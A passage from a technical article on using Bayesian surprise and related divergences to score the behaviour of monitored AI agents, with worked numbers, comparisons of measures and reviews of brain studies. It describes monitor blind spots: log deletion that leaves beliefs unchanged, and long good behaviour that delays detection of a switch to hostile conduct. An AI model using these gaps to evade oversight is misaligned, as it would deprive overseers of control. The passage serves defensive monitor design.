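Some of the premises are hard to give up, such as the requirement that the measure be zero when beliefs don't change. Leinster points out that Σ P(i) × log (1 / Q(i)) satisfies all his other conditions, but a monitor that used it would record 0.54 bits for an observation that left the starting prior unchanged.

The condition on limits excludes a measure, given by Baez and Fritz, that meets their other premises and is measurable but fails this condition. That measure is zero if the same options remain possible after the update, and infinite otherwise, so an observer using it would learn nothing from evidence that doesn't rule out an option. In the running example, no step rules out a model, so every reading would be zero. Leinster needs only measurability because he considers only measures with finite values.

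The remaining premise, the chain rule, is the easiest to attack. It weights the question "B or C" by the probability of "not A", and that weight is a choice. Leinster also proves that a different weight leads to a different measure. When the weight is the posterior probability to the power q times the prior probability to the power 1 − q, he obtains exactly one family of measures, with KL divergence at q = 1. At q = 2, the weight of "B or C" after the outside read is 0.609² / 0.1 = 3.7, and the total score is 4.09, which is no longer in bits. A critic who prefers this measure has to explain why a question that may not arise should count almost four times.

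A more moderate critic could ask for less. Suppose one observer monitors two unrelated agents. It's reasonable to want the two scores to add up, and this is a weaker demand than the chain rule, which also covers questions that depend on each other. It's reasonable, too, that blurring the distinctions between models should never raise a score. Balsubramani (2026), in *All you need is log*, sets out what these two demands allow. The answer, which other mathematicians proved earlier, is any positive mixture of Rényi divergences, in either direction:

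Rényi divergence of order t = 1 / (t − 1) × log₂ Σ P(i)^t × Q(i)^(1 − t)

KL divergence is the limit as the order t approaches 1. With the posterior as P, the outside read scores 0.53 bits at order ½, 1.23 at order 1, 2.35 at order 2 and 3.71 at infinite order, where the score depends only on the model whose probability grew by the largest factor. If independent scores don't have to add up, the options also include a large class called the f-divergences.

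*Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (2026), by Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries, narrows the choice further, starting from a different problem. Someone has a prior and some partial information, and adopts the beliefs closest to the prior that fit the information. The problem is to decide which divergence should define "closest". Their example is a building with an unknown number of people in each room.

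The first requirements concern different ways of describing the same problem. News about one floor shouldn't affect estimates for another, and information about whole floors shouldn't depend on whether the description mentions rooms. Only the f-divergences meet these requirements. If the split between a floor's rooms must also be independent of the floor's total, only the α-divergences remain, a narrower family closely related to Rényi's. If the same independence must hold for every weighted total, such as a floor's rent when each room has its own rate, only KL divergence remains.

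The last requirement closes a gap in the axioms for KL divergence that John Shore and Rodney Johnson published in 1980. Jos Uffink objected in 1995 that those axioms also allow the Rényi family. According to Trésor and colleagues, they do so because none of them controls reweighting. A critic can still reject the preceding condition, the one about rent.

The 2026 result is also about choosing beliefs, whereas a monitor already has its posterior and only needs to score the change. Conditioning on an observation moves an observer to the closest beliefs that fit it, whichever of these f-divergences measures closeness, so using Bayes' rule doesn't commit the observer to KL divergence.

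Leinster (2020) remarks in the introduction to *Entropy and diversity* that what counts as a desirable property depends on one's perspective. He is discussing biodiversity, where some ecologists want a rare species to count as much as a common one and others care about the balance of the whole community. A person choosing a measure for a monitor faces a similar decision about how much improbable models should count.

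### The claim to be the only consistent formulation

Itti and Baldi's claim that their definition of surprise is "the only consistent formulation under minimal axiomatic assumptions" holds for only part of the definition. From the usual axiomatic case for Bayes' rule, they conclude that a consistent definition must involve probabilities, a prior and a posterior. This is persuasive, but it supports only "some distance measure" between the prior and posterior. They choose KL divergence for its "well-known theoretical advantages", naming only that it doesn't depend on parameterisation.

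Every f-divergence has that advantage, so it isn't a reason to choose KL over the others. It also doesn't determine the direction. Baldi had given the same reason in 2002 for a formula with the prior first, and the two versions can't both be the only consistent one.

The uniqueness theorems can repair most of the argument. If an observer wants the measure to satisfy the chain rule, with the posterior probabilities as weights, then it must be KL divergence with the posterior first. But the chain rule is a stronger assumption than rational belief requires. An observer who scored updates with a Rényi divergence would hold the same beliefs, make the same forecasts and break no law of probability.

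### The rivals on one update

The table compares six measures on the software agent's two possible first steps to show how much the choice of measure matters. A high ratio means the outside read stands out clearly from an ordinary step.

| Measure | Outside read | Ordinary step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, posterior first | 1.234 bits | 0.0083 bits | 148 |
| KL, prior first | 0.838 bits | 0.0105 bits | 80 |
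| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.228 bits | 0.0023 bits | 99 |
| Total variation | 0.509 | 0.0245 | 21 |
| Wasserstein distance between rates | 0.188 | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Drop in entropy | −1.024 bits | 0.117 bits | none |

The drop in entropy is the weakest candidate. Baldi rejected it because it can be negative, as it is here for the more important of the two events. It can also be zero when beliefs reverse completely. If two models swap probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy stays the same, while the KL divergence is 2.54 bits. The drop in entropy also depends on how the observer lists the models. After the outside read, entropy rises by 1.02 bits, but it rises by only 0.52 bits if Model A is listed twice with half its probability on each entry, even though the agent and the evidence are the same.

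Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. It is easy to explain because it equals the largest change in the probability of any statement about the models. Here, that is the 0.51 fall in the probability that the agent is following Model A. But total variation treats changes of the same size alike, whatever the starting probability. A rise from 0.001 to 0.011 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 both score 0.01, whereas KL divergence with the posterior first is about eighty times as large for the rise from 0.001. Total variation also does not satisfy the chain rule. It is 0.509 for "A or not A" and 0.509 for the whole update, so the shift from Model B towards Model C adds nothing.

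The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other, where each amount moved is multiplied by the distance between the two models. The observer therefore has to supply the distances. The table uses the difference between the models' rates of outside reads, so A and B are 0.18 apart and B and C are 0.40 apart. On this scale, the two stretches contribute about equally to the score. On a scale of log odds, the stretch from A to B contributes three times as much as the one from B to C. The measure fails the requirement about parameters because it is designed to take distances between models into account.

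Accounting for how similar the possible agents are has some appeal, since KL divergence ignores that a careless agent is more like a good one than a hostile one is. But the problem is smaller than it looks. If two models make nearly the same predictions, a single observation moves hardly any probability between them. If their predictions differ in a harmless way, such as which of two methods the agent uses for the same task, the chain rule lets the observer merge the models before scoring.

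Total variation and the Wasserstein distance have the same ratio in the table because both grow in proportion to the shift from prior to posterior. The prior is the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each kind of step is, so the shift after an outside read must be 0.954 / 0.046 = 20.7 times as large as the opposite shift after an ordinary step. Any measure proportional to the shift gives this ratio, whatever the likelihoods are. KL divergence grows faster than the shift, so it separates the two events more sharply.

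The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Gelpí and colleagues used for their restaurant walks, is a serious alternative. It averages the KL divergences of the prior and the posterior from their midpoint. It is symmetric and never exceeds one bit, so it requires no choice of direction and never gives infinite readings. But it does not obey the chain rule in its simple form. For the parts to add up after the outside read, "B or C" would need a weight of 0.16, which is neither the prior nor the posterior probability of "not A". The one-bit limit also compresses the largest changes, which are the most important ones to tell apart in monitoring.

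Another alternative keeps KL divergence but applies it to forecasts. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compare 18 definitions from neuroscience and psychology, including "postdictive surprise", which measures the change in what the observer expects to see next. The outside read raises the forecast probability of another one from 0.046 to 0.234. With the new forecast as the first argument, the divergence is 0.31 bits, a quarter of the Bayesian surprise. Postdictive surprise is unaffected by any shift in belief between models that leaves the next forecast unchanged. This is a drawback for a monitor, because a careless agent and a hostile one can call for very different responses even when both are expected to take the same next step.

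### Prior first or posterior first

Authors still differ over the direction. Modirshanechi and colleagues keep Baldi's original order, with the prior first, while *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* follows Itti and Baldi in putting the posterior first. *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) gives both forms. Baldi thought the asymmetry doesn't matter in most cases, and that anyone who minds it can make the measure symmetric, for example by adding the divergences in both directions.

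The direction of the divergence matters in monitoring. The outside read scores 1.23 bits with the posterior first and 0.84 bits with the prior first, while the ordinary step scores slightly less with the posterior first than with the prior first. Putting the posterior first therefore makes the contrast between the two events nearly twice as strong.

KL divergence weights the change in each model's probability by the observer's current belief in that model if the posterior comes first, and by the earlier belief if the prior comes first. The chain rule holds in both directions, but the weight of "B or C" after the outside read is 0.609 with the posterior first and 0.1 with the prior first. With the prior first, the distinction between a careless agent and one with another goal contributes only 0.017 bits, because the observer thought beforehand that the question would probably not arise. The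 uniqueness theorems don't give a reason to prefer either direction, since each is the unique answer for its own version of the chain rule.

For a more extreme case, suppose there are only two models, "harmless" and "hostile". One observation raises the probability of "hostile" from 0.001 to 0.5, and a later one lowers it back to 0.001.

| Update | Posterior first | Prior first |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion arises: 0.001 to 0.5 | 3.98 bits | 0.99 bits |
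| Suspicion disappears: 0.5 to 0.001 | 0.99 bits | 3.98 bits |

With the prior first, the score is four times as high when the suspicion ends as when it begins. A rise to 0.5 in the probability of "hostile" never scores more than one bit in this direction, however low the probability was at the start, whereas the score with the posterior first keeps growing as the starting probability falls. A monitor's main purpose is to detect when an unlikely and worrying explanation has become likely, so it should put the posterior first.

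Zero probabilities are the other practical problem. If an observation has zero probability under some model, that model's posterior is zero and the divergence with the prior first is infinite, even if the model's prior probability was only 0.001. With the posterior first, ruling out the same model gives a divergence of 0.0014 bits if the odds between the other models don't change. A language model that supplies likelihoods of exactly zero, as GPT-4o often did in the experiments on "Bayesian hypocrisy", could therefore produce infinite readings by ruling out models that were already considered very unlikely.

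An engineer could replace every zero with a tiny positive number, but the score would then depend on the number chosen. For example, if a model has a prior of 0.01 and the observation has an overall probability of 0.046, the model contributes 0.15 bits to the score when the substitute is one in a million and 0.35 bits when it is one in a trillion.

The score with the posterior first is finite as long as every model on the list starts with some probability. It can't exceed the logarithm of one over the smallest prior probability, which is log₂ (1 / 0.02) = 5.64 bits for the starting prior. Only certainty about Model C would reach that limit. The surprisal of the observation sets another limit, here 4.44 bits, because the Bayesian surprise is the surprisal minus 3.21 bits. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that the score with the prior first is the average of the models' surprisals, weighted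 by the prior, minus the observer's surprisal. For the outside read that is 5.28 − 4.44 = 0.84 bits. One model that gave the event almost no probability can make this average arbitrarily high.

The posterior has to come first in the KL divergence for the readings to agree on average with the usual theory of experiments. Lindley's expected information gain is the average of the scores with the posterior first, which is 0.065 bits for the software agent's next step. With the prior first, the average is 0.049 bits, and Baldi identifies this as Lindley's quantity with the two arguments swapped.

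The other point comes from *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning* (Toda, 2011), which starts with the information gained about a single hypothesis. The measure of this gain should be smooth, depend only on the hypothesis's prior and posterior, and increase with the posterior. It should also be zero when the two are equal, give the same total whether the probability changes in one step or several, and stay the same if both are multiplied by the same number. The only solution is a multiple of log (posterior / prior), which in base 2 is the number of "wows". Averaging it over the hypotheses with the posterior as weights gives KL divergence with the posterior first. Averaging it with the prior as weights would give −0.84 bits for the outside read, a negative gain from an informative observation.

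The multiplication condition is the most questionable one here because it treats a rise from one in a million to ten in a million the same as a rise from 0.1 to 1. The smaller rise adds little to the divergence, because each model's contribution is weighted by its posterior probability. This weighting also makes the divergence less sensitive to the rejection of a model the observer once trusted. If the probability of "harmless" falls from 0.5 to zero, the score is just one bit, so a monitor that must detect when a trusted explanation fails should also record that explanation's probability.

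## Changed beliefs compared with improbable observations

A monitor could raise an alarm when an observation has high surprisal, instead of measuring belief change. The two measures often agree, as with the outside read, which scores high on both, and the ordinary step, which scores low on both. They disagree when an observation is about equally improbable under every candidate model, because surprisal is then high but beliefs barely change, and only a monitor that uses surprisal would raise an alarm.

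### Dividing surprisal into two parts

Dividing both sides of Bayes' rule by the prior gives, for every candidate model:

P(M | x) / P(M) = P(x | M) / P(x)

Take the logarithm of both sides and average over the models, with the posterior probabilities as weights. The left-hand side becomes the Bayesian surprise. On the right-hand side, P(x) is the same for every model, so it contributes the surprisal of x. Moving the other term across gives:

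surprisal of x = Bayesian surprise + Σ P(M | x) × log₂ (1 / P(x | M))

The sum averages the models' surprisals for the observation, weighted by the posterior. It measures how improbable the observation still seems to the observer after updating. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* states the same identity and calls this sum "perceived uncertainty".

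For the outside read, the 4.44 bits of surprisal consist of 1.23 bits of changed belief and 3.21 bits of remaining surprisal. The remaining surprisal is large because Model A is still the most probable model, and it assigned the read a probability of only 0.02. For the ordinary step, the changed belief is 0.008 bits and the remaining surprisal is 0.060 bits.

An action can't have a probability above 1, so the remaining part can't be negative. Bayesian surprise therefore never exceeds surprisal if the observations are discrete, meaning drawn from a list of separate possibilities. For example, a Bayesian surprise of 3 bits requires an observation that the observer gave a probability of one eighth or less. The two measures are equal only if every model with nonzero probability after the update had predicted the observation with certainty.

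This limit holds only when the posterior is the first argument of the divergence. Suppose two models are equally probable, and an action has probability 1 under one of them and 0.0001 under the other. The action's surprisal is 1 bit. The divergence is just under 1 bit with the posterior first, but 5.6 bits with the prior first.

Continuous measurements, such as the time an agent takes over a step, can also break the limit, because a probability density can be greater than 1. If the density at the observed time is 5 per second, the surprisal is −2.32 bits. In milliseconds, the same density is 0.005 per millisecond and the surprisal is 7.64 bits. The Bayesian surprise is the same in both units, because changing the unit multiplies every model's likelihood by the same factor.

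### Television snow and a deleted log

Itti and Baldi illustrate the difference with a shower of randomly coloured pixels. The pixels keep activating simple detectors of colour and motion but soon stop being surprising. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls the television version the "snow-screen paradox".

Suppose a screen has 100 pixels, each black or white, and a viewer thinks there is a 0.01 probability that the aerial has failed. If it has failed, the screen shows snow, in which all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns are equally probable and each has a surprisal of 100 bits. A normal programme would hardly ever produce such a pattern. The first frame of snow has a surprisal of 106.6 bits, of which 6.6 bits are Bayesian surprise, because the viewer becomes practically certain that the aerial has failed. The second frame shows a different pattern and has 100 bits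 of surprisal, but almost no Bayesian surprise, because the viewer was already practically certain of the failure.

Software logs contain many improbable details that don't help distinguish between models of the agent. Suppose the agent creates a temporary file at every ordinary step and picks one of 1,000 equally probable names, whichever model is true. If the observer records the name, the surprisal of an ordinary step rises from 0.07 to 10.03 bits, more than twice that of the outside read. The Bayesian surprise stays at 0.008 bits. Recording details that all the models predict equally well can therefore affect a surprisal alarm, but it doesn't change the Bayesian surprise.

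This advantage becomes a weakness when the candidate models omit a possibility. Suppose the agent deletes its own log, which the engineer who wrote the models hadn't considered. Each model assigns the deletion a probability of 0.001, subtracted from the probability it gives an ordinary step. The deletion has a surprisal of 9.97 bits, but all three likelihoods are equal, so Bayes' rule leaves the beliefs unchanged and the Bayesian surprise is zero.

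| Observation | Surprisal, in bits | Bayesian surprise, in bits | Remaining surprisal, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Outside read | 4.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary step with a random file name | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Deleted log | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| First frame of snow | 106.6 | 6.6 | 100.0 |
| Second frame of snow | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The random file name and the deleted log have nearly the same scores. Both trigger an alarm based on surprisal but not one based on Bayesian surprise.

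### The dispute over outliers

Itti and Baldi would call the deleted log a false positive if a monitor flagged it. They discuss an observation that is very improbable under both of two hypotheses. An outlier detector would flag that observation even though it doesn't help anyone decide between the hypotheses.

Itti and Baldi also object to the common shortcut of judging each observation by the single best model. After the first outside read, Model A is still the best model of the software agent. A second outside read has a surprisal of 5.64 bits under Model A alone, but only 2.10 bits under the observer's full forecast, because Models B and C are nearly as probable as A and predict more reads. Using the full forecast corrects this error, but Itti and Baldi think it only moves the problem into a different class of models. It also doesn't help with the deleted log, which is improbable under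 the full forecast too.

Psychologists can produce the same kind of event in the laboratory. In the task described in *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs*, people see a shape and hear a tone, each of which can be good or bad. Only one of them currently predicts whether they will win or lose money, and it is right 90% of the time. The participants have to work out which one.

Suppose someone is 90% sure that the shape matters. If both cues are good and the person loses money, the loss had a probability of 0.1 whichever sense matters, so it has 3.32 bits of surprisal but no Bayesian surprise. If the shape is good and the tone is bad, a loss has only 2.47 bits of surprisal, but it lowers the person's confidence in the shape to 50%, which gives 0.74 bits of Bayesian surprise. The second loss is more useful for learning which sense to trust, even though it is less improbable, and this supports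 Itti and Baldi's view.

The argument for flagging the deleted log is that a safety monitor is meant to do more than choose between the models on its list. The KL divergence of zero shows only that all three models gave the deletion the same low probability. The engineer had set those equal likelihoods without thinking about deleted logs, so the zero reflects a gap in the engineer's work as much as anything the agent did. A careful engineer might have given the deletion a probability of 0.0001 under Model A and 0.01 under Model C, and the same event would then have changed the observer's beliefs considerably.

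The shape of the likelihood can have the same effect on measured quantities. Suppose an observer believes that an agent's typical step takes 10 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1 second, and that individual steps vary around the typical time with a standard deviation of 1 second. If both distributions are normal, a 14-second step produces 3.0 bits of Bayesian surprise and a 20-second step produces 18.2 bits.

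*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions* calls this unlimited growth unrealistic for people, because their mental resources are limited, and adds a flat background to the likelihood. In the example, this background could be a 1% chance that the clock has glitched and shows any time within a 100-second range. The 14-second step still scores 2.9 bits, but the 20-second step now scores less than a millionth of a bit, because the observer attributes it to a clock glitch. As the surprisal grows, the Bayesian surprise first rises and then falls towards zero. An engineer who adds a glitch term to make a monitor robust may therefore stop it from reacting to the most extreme behaviour.

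Surprisal doesn't identify the deletion as worrying either, because it gives a random file name the same score. The deletion is worrying because it could hide other actions, and neither measure accounts for harm. The observer can separate the two cases by grouping all file names as "ordinary" and keeping "deletes a log" as a separate category, but someone must decide beforehand which distinctions matter.

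A safety monitor should therefore record both Bayesian surprise and surprisal, with surprisal calculated over categories chosen by a person. Bayesian surprise shows when the observer has reason to switch explanations. A high remaining surprisal shows that even the best explanations made the event improbable, but the observer needs a separate test to judge whether any of them fits the agent. A plain rule is more dependable than either score for acts that call for a response under any explanation, such as deleting a log.

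### Eighteen definitions of surprise

The disagreement is partly about what the word "surprise" means. The 18 definitions compared by Modirshanechi and colleagues come from ten basic measures, some of which have two versions, depending on whether the observer allows for a sudden change in the environment. Earlier authors had distinguished "puzzlement", which is about how puzzling an observation is, from "enlightenment", which is about how much the observer learns from it. Modirshanechi and colleagues divide puzzlement into three, which makes four categories in all:

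- Prediction surprise measures how badly the observer predicted the observation. Surprisal belongs to this category, as do measures of the distance between a predicted number and the actual one.
- Change-point detection surprise measures how strongly the observation suggests that the environment has changed. The main example is the Bayes factor surprise.
- Confidence-corrected surprise also takes into account how confident the observer was beforehand.
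- Information gain surprise measures how far the observation changes the observer's beliefs or forecasts. Bayesian surprise belongs to this category.

The deleted log scores high in the first category and zero in the last, so whether it counts as surprising depends on the definition.

Modirshanechi and colleagues also show which definitions of surprise are equivalent. They call two measures indistinguishable if one always rises when the other does, as surprisal and 1 − P(x) do. An alarm set at 4.44 bits of surprisal reacts to exactly the same observations as one set at 0.954 on the 1 − P(x) scale, so there is no point in testing one against the other. Bayesian surprise is distinguishable from surprisal because it depends on the full set of beliefs and can't be calculated from P(x) alone.

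Postdictive surprise, the other measure of information gain, compares forecasts instead of beliefs. Kolossa, Kopp and Fingscheidt (2015), in *A Computational Analysis of the Bayesian Brain*, treat the two as separate steps, which they call belief updating and prediction updating. With the new forecast first, the formula is:

postdictive surprise = Σ F_new(y) × log₂ (F_new(y) / F_old(y))

F_old and F_new are the observer's forecasts before and after the observation, and the sum runs over everything the agent might do next. Each forecast is an average of the candidate models' predictions, so beliefs can change without changing the forecast for a given step, but that forecast can't change unless the beliefs do. Postdictive surprise therefore never exceeds Bayesian surprise.

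Comparing forecasts from one step to the next gives less detail than Bayesian surprise, but it also works for a program that only forecasts the agent's next action. Such a program has no list of candidate models, so Bayesian surprise can't be computed for it.

### Where people look

Itti and Baldi tested whether surprising parts of a video attract the eye. Eight people aged 23 to 32 each watched some of 50 video clips, with four people watching each clip. The clips showed crowded outdoor scenes, video games and television broadcasts, and lasted just over 25 minutes in total. A camera tracked the viewers' right eyes and recorded 10,192 saccades in total, the quick jumps the eye makes from one point to another.

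A program computed six maps of every frame. Three showed fixed features of the image: local contrast, edges and entropy. The others showed motion, saliency (how much of an outlier a place is) and Bayesian surprise. A good map had high values where people looked and low values elsewhere. The researchers scored each map by the KL divergence between its values at the places where people looked and its values at random places.

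The surprise map scored nearly 20% higher than saliency, the second-best map, and 60% higher than entropy, the best of the fixed features. Viewers directed 72% of their saccades to places more surprising than average. The share rose to 76% where at least two viewers chose the same place, 80% where at least three did, and 84% where all four did. Since only a few places on the map were very surprising, a random choice would probably have landed above the average less than half the time. A map made from three viewers' eye movements still predicted the fourth viewer's eye movements better than any of the six computed maps did.

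This is good evidence that belief change in a simple visual model predicts where people look, but weak evidence about whether it can detect anomalies. The clips had no hidden faults or misbehaving agents, so the experiment couldn't measure missed cases or false alarms. The candidate models described small patches of the image using 72 detectors of features such as colour and motion, and did not represent viewers' beliefs about the people on screen. The comparison with saliency also isn't a clean test of Bayesian surprise against surprisal, which would require calculating both from the same candidate models.

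In a more recent experiment with sound, surprisal predicted listeners' ratings better than Bayesian surprise did. Anikin (2026), in *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, asked 195 listeners to rate how predictable they found sequences of animal calls and noises. The 300 artificial sequences each lasted about seven seconds and varied in how irregular the rhythm and the sounds themselves were. The average surprisal of a sequence correlated with its rated unpredictability at more than 0.6, while the best correlation for Bayesian surprise was 0.25.

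The question favoured surprisal because it was about whether the listeners knew exactly what was coming next. Anikin also used rough versions of both measures. The program fitted a bell curve to the recent sound in each frequency band. It scored surprisal by how far each new moment fell from the centre of the curve, and Bayesian surprise by the KL divergence between the old and new curves. The program did not weigh competing explanations of the sound, so its Bayesian surprise is closer to a change of forecast than a change of belief.

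Within a single sequence, the two measures had a correlation above 0.9 after Anikin took the logarithm of the Bayesian surprise. They were high at the same moments and differed mainly in how well their averages matched the ratings of whole sequences. Anikin points out that finding brief, unexpected events is a separate task. That task matters more for an alarm.

### Updating and surprisal in the brain

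Neuroscientists have tried to find out whether the brain responds separately to improbable events and to events that change beliefs, which is difficult because the two usually occur together. *Dissociable effects of surprise and model update* (O'Reilly, Schüffelgen and colleagues, 2013) separated them with an experiment in which seventeen people looked as quickly as possible at dots that appeared on a circle around the centre of a screen. The coloured dots appeared in roughly the same part of the circle for 10 to 20 trials and then moved to another part, and a change of colour showed participants that the dots had moved. A quarter of the dots were grey and appeared anywhere on the circle, and participants knew that these did not help predict where later dots would appear.

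A grey dot in an unexpected place, like the deleted log, is improbable but gives no reason to revise a belief, and the participants treated it that way. They were slower to reach both the grey dot and the first dot of a new colour. On the trial after a grey dot, they took 408 milliseconds, close to their usual 402. They were also back to normal speed by the second dot of a new colour, so one dot was enough for them to learn the new position. They looked longer at dots that gave reason to update a belief, but not at the grey ones.

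Brain scans showed a similar division. Activity in the posterior parietal cortex varied with surprisal, while the anterior cingulate cortex was active when people updated their expectations. O'Reilly and colleagues measured updating as the KL divergence between forecasts of the dot's position, so their result is about postdictive surprise rather than Bayesian surprise in the strict sense.

The experiment by Kolossa and colleagues is closer to a monitor's calculation. People watched four balls come out of a hidden urn and had to infer its type, so the urn types were the candidate models and the balls were the observations. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp. An early wave called the P3a varied with belief updating, a wave further back on the head called the P3b varied with surprisal, and a later slow wave varied with the updating of forecasts. The match improved when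 the model allowed for how people distort probabilities, a distortion that made the average participant less certain than an ideal observer.

Later work makes the division look less clear. *An event-related potentials account of brain predictive coding* (Gómez, Arjona and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which a cue correctly predicted a target's location in 50%, 68% or 86% of trials. The P3b was larger after a misleading cue, and the difference grew as the cue became more reliable. Gómez and colleagues interpret this as people updating their trust in the cue. Surprisal would explain the result equally well, because a target away from the cued location is more improbable when the cue is usually right.

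Pupil size also varies with both measures. In *Pupil dilation offers a time-window on prediction error* (2026), Colizoli, van Leeuwen and colleagues had 24 people predict which way a striped pattern would tilt, using a cue that was right 80% of the time. Bayesian surprise and surprisal had a correlation of only 0.09 in this task, so the researchers could separate their effects. In the first second or so after the pattern appeared, pupils were smaller when Bayesian surprise was higher and larger when surprisal was higher. At two and a half seconds, only surprisal still had an effect. A second task, with 47 people and pairs of letters and colours, also showed an early link with Bayesian surprise, but its direction differed between the tasks, so a large pupil is not a reliable sign that someone's beliefs have changed.

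It is also unclear which brain regions respond to updating and which to surprise. According to *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, two imaging studies linked the upper part of the anterior cingulate cortex to updating, but a third linked it to surprise and found no region that responded to updating alone. The paper suggests that some tasks may not fully separate the mental processes of learning from an odd event and dismissing it.

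## Why the signal fades and how to keep it responsive

The longer an observer watches a well-behaved agent, the less any single event changes the observer's beliefs. If the software agent makes an outside read after 50 ordinary steps, the read scores 0.00007 bits of Bayesian surprise, compared with 1.23 bits at the start. Before the read, the observer gives Model B a probability of about three in a million, and Model C less than one in a billion billion. The read makes Model B ten times as probable, but that is still only about 30 in a million.

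### How fast the surprise falls

With a short list of distinct models, the surprise falls geometrically. Each ordinary step multiplies the odds of Model B against Model A by 0.8 / 0.98 = 0.816. Once Model B's probability is small, the surprise from the next read is proportional to that probability, so the surprise falls by 18% with each ordinary step and halves in about three and a half steps. An agent that follows Model A also slips occasionally, which slows the average fall to about 14% a step.

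After the 50 ordinary steps, Model B needs six reads in a row to overtake Model A. The reads score 0.00007, 0.0007, 0.007, 0.07, 0.48 and 0.85 bits, so the signal stays close to zero for the first four. Model C explains a string of reads better than Model B does, but its probability is by then so far below Model B's that it needs 33 reads in a row to overtake it.

The delay also grows with the number of ordinary steps before the agent's behavior changes. If the agent starts to follow Model C after 50 ordinary steps, the observer needs about ten more steps to abandon Model A. After 500, it needs about 80. An agent that behaved well for long enough could therefore misbehave for a long time before the observer's beliefs reflected it.

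The fall is slower when the observer learns a continuous quantity, such as the agent's rate of outside reads, which could be any number from 0 to 1. Baldi showed that the surprise per observation then falls as 1/N, where N is the number of observations so far. For events that make up a share p of the observations, the surprise from one more event is at most about:

(1 − p) / (p × N)

Divergence is measured here in nats, which use natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. For a measured quantity with a known spread, such as the time a step takes, a typical measurement produces a KL divergence of about 1 / (2(N + 1)) nats. Baldi put the prior first in the divergence, but both orders give nearly the same value when the update is small.

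Suppose an observer starts by treating every rate of outside reads as equally probable, and the agent makes outside reads on 2% of steps. KL(posterior ‖ prior) for one more outside read is 0.22 bits after 100 steps, 0.033 bits after 1,000 and 0.0035 bits after 10,000.

The product p × N in Baldi's formula is the number of reads the observer has already seen. The surprise from a read therefore fades with the number of earlier reads, not the number of ordinary steps. An observer that has seen no reads gets 0.60 bits from the first read after 50 ordinary steps and 0.61 bits after 500. An observer that learns a rate stays far more responsive to rare events than one that chooses between three fixed rates.

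*Mutual Information Surprise* describes the fading as growing stubbornness. Its example is the discovery of the J particle, which lived unusually long for its class. Physicists had so much data on particle lifetimes that, under ordinary updating, one more measurement would barely have changed their beliefs, so Bayesian surprise would have been too low to flag the discovery.

The signal fades because the observer mistakenly assumes that the agent can't change. If the agent did follow one model forever, the calculation would be correct: 50 ordinary steps would be overwhelming evidence against Model C, and a single read should barely change the observer's beliefs.

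### Forgetting

The simplest remedy is to mix a little of the starting prior back into the beliefs before each observation:

prior for the next step = (1 − c) × current posterior + c × starting prior

The number c is the change probability. *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2019) explains that using c is exact Bayesian reasoning if, at every step, the world has probability c of switching to a new model drawn at random from the starting prior. The paper's example is a friend who reaches a coffee shop at about the same time every day until a new bridge shortens the route.

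With c = 0.01, the probability of Model B levels off at about 0.3% during a quiet run instead of shrinking towards zero. Three successive reads then score 0.11, 0.97 and 1.05 bits. After the third, Model C is the most probable explanation, at 64%.

The drawback of forgetting is a steady supply of false alarms. An agent that follows Model A still makes an outside read about once in 50 steps, and an observer who forgets never quite learns to ignore these reads. The table shows the effect of different values of c after a long quiet run, or after 50 ordinary steps where c is zero. The last column assumes an alarm at 0.5 bits and an agent that never leaves Model A.

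| Change probability c | First read, in bits | Second read in a row | Third read in a row | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00007 | 0.0007 | 0.007 | almost never |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 1.40 | thousands of steps apart |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 1.05 | roughly every 800 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 1.21 | 0.48 | about every 50 steps |

At c = 0.01, the false alarms come from pairs of slips at most three steps apart. At c = 0.1, every isolated slip sets off the alarm, so the monitor just counts outside reads.

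Liakoni and colleagues also tested what happens when the assumed change probability is wrong. They measured the squared error of the observer's estimates, not false alarms. With precise observations, all their algorithms had much larger errors if they assumed a change probability of 0.004 and the real one was higher. With very noisy observations, the same mistake only slightly increased the error of the better algorithms. Setting the change probability too low is therefore a bigger risk when observations are precise.

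### Beliefs before or after mixing

Forgetting makes the word "prior" ambiguous, because the observer now holds two sets of beliefs between observations, the last posterior and the mixture. Modirshanechi and colleagues define Bayesian surprise both ways, comparing the new posterior with either the mixture or the last posterior. They find the comparison with the mixture more consistent with Baldi's original idea, since an observer who knows that the agent may change should already have allowed for it. They find the comparison with the last posterior more intuitive from the viewpoint of neuroscience.

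Both definitions put the prior first. With the posterior first, the first outside read after a long quiet run scores 0.11 bits under the first definition and 0.14 under the second. The definitions differ most clearly on events that carry no evidence. A deleted log, which is equally improbable under all three models, scores exactly zero under the first definition but 0.0003 bits under the second, because the mixing itself has changed the beliefs.

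A monitor should use the first definition because it isolates the effect of the observation and preserves the rule that surprisal is the sum of Bayesian surprise and remaining surprisal. All other figures for forgetting in this section use that definition.

### Sliding windows

An observer can instead discard old evidence completely and calculate its beliefs from the starting prior and the last W observations:

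P(M | last W observations) ∝ starting P(M) × product of the last W likelihoods

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer still has to scale the results to add up to one. The evidence against any model is limited to what W observations can provide. After a quiet run, the first outside read scores 0.64 bits with a window of 5 steps and 0.04 bits with a window of 20. With an alarm threshold of 0.5 bits, the short window therefore raises a false alarm at every isolated slip, the same weakness as forgetting at c = 0.1.

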